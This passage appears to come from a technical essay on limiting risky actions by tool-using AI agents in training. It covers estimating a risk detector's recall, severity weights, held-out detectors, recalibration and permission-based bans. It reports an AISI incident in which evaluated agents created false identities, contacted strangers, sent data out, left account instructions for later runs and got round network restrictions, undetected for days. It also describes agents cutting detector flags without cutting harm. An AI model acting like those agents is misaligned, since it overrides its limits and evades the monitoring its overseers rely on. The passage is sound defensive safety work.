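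The actions also weren't independent. AISI says they fell into a few connected behaviours and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Counting each connected behaviour once would give a much lower figure, and counting every message the agent sent might give a higher one. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them, which a budget that resets with every run can't account for.

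The figure of 19 comes from a later review, in which AISI combined automated transcript scanning with expert reading. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. No monitor built for the exercise covered the runs. A counter that relied on what AISI could see at the time would have shown zero for most of that period, however strict its limit.

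AISI writes in the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, that the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm in the real world. But it also says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful. The absence of known harm is therefore poor evidence that the 19 actions carried little risk.

AISI cautions that the test conditions were unusually permissive, that errors in the instructions led some agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, and that it isn't clear when the agents understood they were affecting the real world. The rate of 0.16 is therefore not an estimate of how often these models behave this way in ordinary use.

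### Estimating what the detector misses

To estimate recall, people have to examine actions that the detector did not flag, because a count of flags doesn't show what the detector missed. For example, Pandit and colleagues note that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords and can miss harmful replies that don't contain them.

Suppose the maintenance agent takes an average of 40 harmless and 1.25 risky actions per task, and the detector flags one of the risky ones on average and raises no false alarms. The detector then misses an average of 0.25 risky actions per task and leaves about 40 actions unflagged, so reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged actions will find about six that it should have flagged. With so few misses to estimate from, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 65% and 92%. Developers who want at most one risky action per task should assume 65% and set the budget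 at 0.65 flagged actions per task.

Random samples are less informative when risky actions are rarer. If reviewers check 1,000 actions that the detector passed and find none that are risky, up to 0.3% of passed actions may still be risky. That is 0.12 risky actions per task, or twelve times a budget of 0.01 flags per task. As with test tasks, reviewers should sample more heavily where a miss would be serious, such as in work on live databases, and weight the results accordingly. They should also read some tasks from beginning to end, because they can't tell from separate commands that the backups were already off when the agent changed the database.

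Auditors make mistakes too, so an audit only measures how well the detector agrees with people. Human judgement is still a better reference than the detector's own output. Recall can change with the agent's behaviour, so developers who audited the detector before training need to audit it again on the policy they deploy.

### Severity weights and their limits

Weighting flags by severity, as described earlier, is the natural way to handle unequal damage, and it works well when the differences are moderate and can be seen in advance. If a file deletion has a weight of 1 and a database change has a weight of 20, training tends to reduce database changes first.

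Weighting flags by damage works much less well for the action that does $1,000,000 of damage once in 10,000 flags. In a training round with 512 attempts and one flag each, that damage occurs about once in 20 rounds. The measured cost is nearly 2,000 per attempt in that round and about 1 in the others. The multiplier rises sharply after this single event and stays high long afterwards. Capping the weight would steady the training but understate the damage.

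The weight also has to be known when the action happens. A deletion may do $1 of damage or $1,000,000 depending on whether anyone has another copy of the file, and the command doesn't show whether a copy exists. Rare disasters need a separate rule, and I think weights are best kept for ordinary differences between classes of action.

### A detector kept out of training

Developers can keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the result. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in this way and found a decline that didn't appear in the scores of the small one used for training. For example, both detectors might average one flag per task before training, while afterwards the training detector averages 0.5 and the other still averages 1. Most of the apparent improvement would then probably be specific to the training detector.

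The comparison can also give a rough estimate of the training detector's recall. If people confirm that 50 of the actions flagged by the second detector are risky, and the training detector flagged 40 of those 50, its recall is about 80%. If it flags only 15 of 50 after training, its recall has fallen to about 30%. This estimate assumes that the two detectors make unrelated errors. If both are built from the same model or the same labelled examples, they will tend to miss the same actions, and the estimate will be too high. The second detector should therefore differ as much as possible from the first. For instance, it could compare files and permissions before and after a task, without reading any commands.

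The second detector also becomes less useful if developers use it to choose between copies of the agent. If they test 20 copies and keep the one with the best result, they are selecting for the detector's errors, as a system that returns the best of N outputs does. They can look at the detector's results often if they don't use them to make this choice, and they should reserve some human audits for the final decision.

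### Recalibrating the detector

A detector needs updating when the agent's behaviour or its surroundings change. Li and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons collected in advance, then keep updating it with new labels while the policy learns. The first stage keeps the labelling manageable, and the second covers situations that only the newer policy gets into.

The drawback of updating the detector is that flag counts from before and after the update are not directly comparable. If an update raises recall from 0.2 to 0.8, an unchanged agent goes from one flag per task to four, and the multiplier will rise as though the agent's behaviour had worsened. The recipe for a tool-using agent therefore kept one version of the detector throughout. Developers can keep the count consistent and still improve the detector if they hold it fixed within a training run and update it between runs. They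 can then apply both versions to the same stored transcripts, restate the budget in terms of the new count, and recalculate earlier results so that comparisons over time remain valid.

Old records are also worth checking with the new version. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. A company that does the same could find that an agent with a good record was never within its budget.

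### Bans on irreversible actions

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, notes that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions. Irreversible actions therefore need a ban, which should be enforced through permissions where possible. For example, an agent whose account has no right to delete the backups cannot delete them, even if the detector fails to recognise the command.

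In the AISI incident, the relevant permission was internet access, which the agents had so that they could download tools. AISI now requires an active justification for granting it and is adding detailed network controls. Allowing downloads only from a short list of sites would probably have prevented the false identities and the messages to strangers. A list of forbidden sites would be weaker, since it covers only the sites somebody thought to include, and one agent got round some network restrictions during the incident.

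Bans have the same weakness at a larger scale, because people have to list the irreversible actions, and combinations of permitted steps can be irreversible too. Bans also block useful work, such as deleting files to free disk space. Developers can often make an action reversible instead, for example by moving deleted files to a holding area for 30 days. That reduces the damage from every deletion, whether or not the detector flags it.

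### When an imperfect count is still worth limiting

An imperfect count can still be useful. Suppose the maintenance agent had three flags per task before training, when the detector's recall was 0.8, and has one afterwards. It took 3.75 risky actions per task before training, and it now takes 1 divided by the current recall. Training has reduced its risky actions as long as recall is still above 0.27.

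The same calculation works for severity. If the average damage per risky action has doubled, recall must be above 53% for total harm to have fallen. In general, total harm falls when the number of flags falls by a larger factor than harm per flag rises. If an agent has cut its flags to a third, harm per flag would have to triple to cancel the benefit. The example of the variant with poor detection shows that this can happen, but there is no reason to assume it without measuring.

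The most direct way to measure harm is to let the agent finish its tasks in the isolated copy of the company's systems and add up the actual damage, such as lost files, minutes of downtime or records that left the system, without using the detector. The developers should do this for agents trained under several budgets, perhaps 3, 1 and 0.3, or for copies saved at different stages of one training run if several runs are too expensive. If damage falls when the budget drops from 3 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.3, the link between flagged actions and damage has held only down to a budget of 1, and the stricter budget lowers performance without reducing damage.

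Ordinary tasks will rarely show the worst damage, so the test needs some tasks where a disaster is possible, with realistic data at stake and no working backup. The test also can't show harm to people outside the company, like the maintainer in the AISI incident. To find that harm, the developers have to rely on reviewers who read the transcripts and ask what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. If the damage rises while the count is still falling, the developers should go back to the last copy of the agent saved before the two diverged, and repair the detector before training further.
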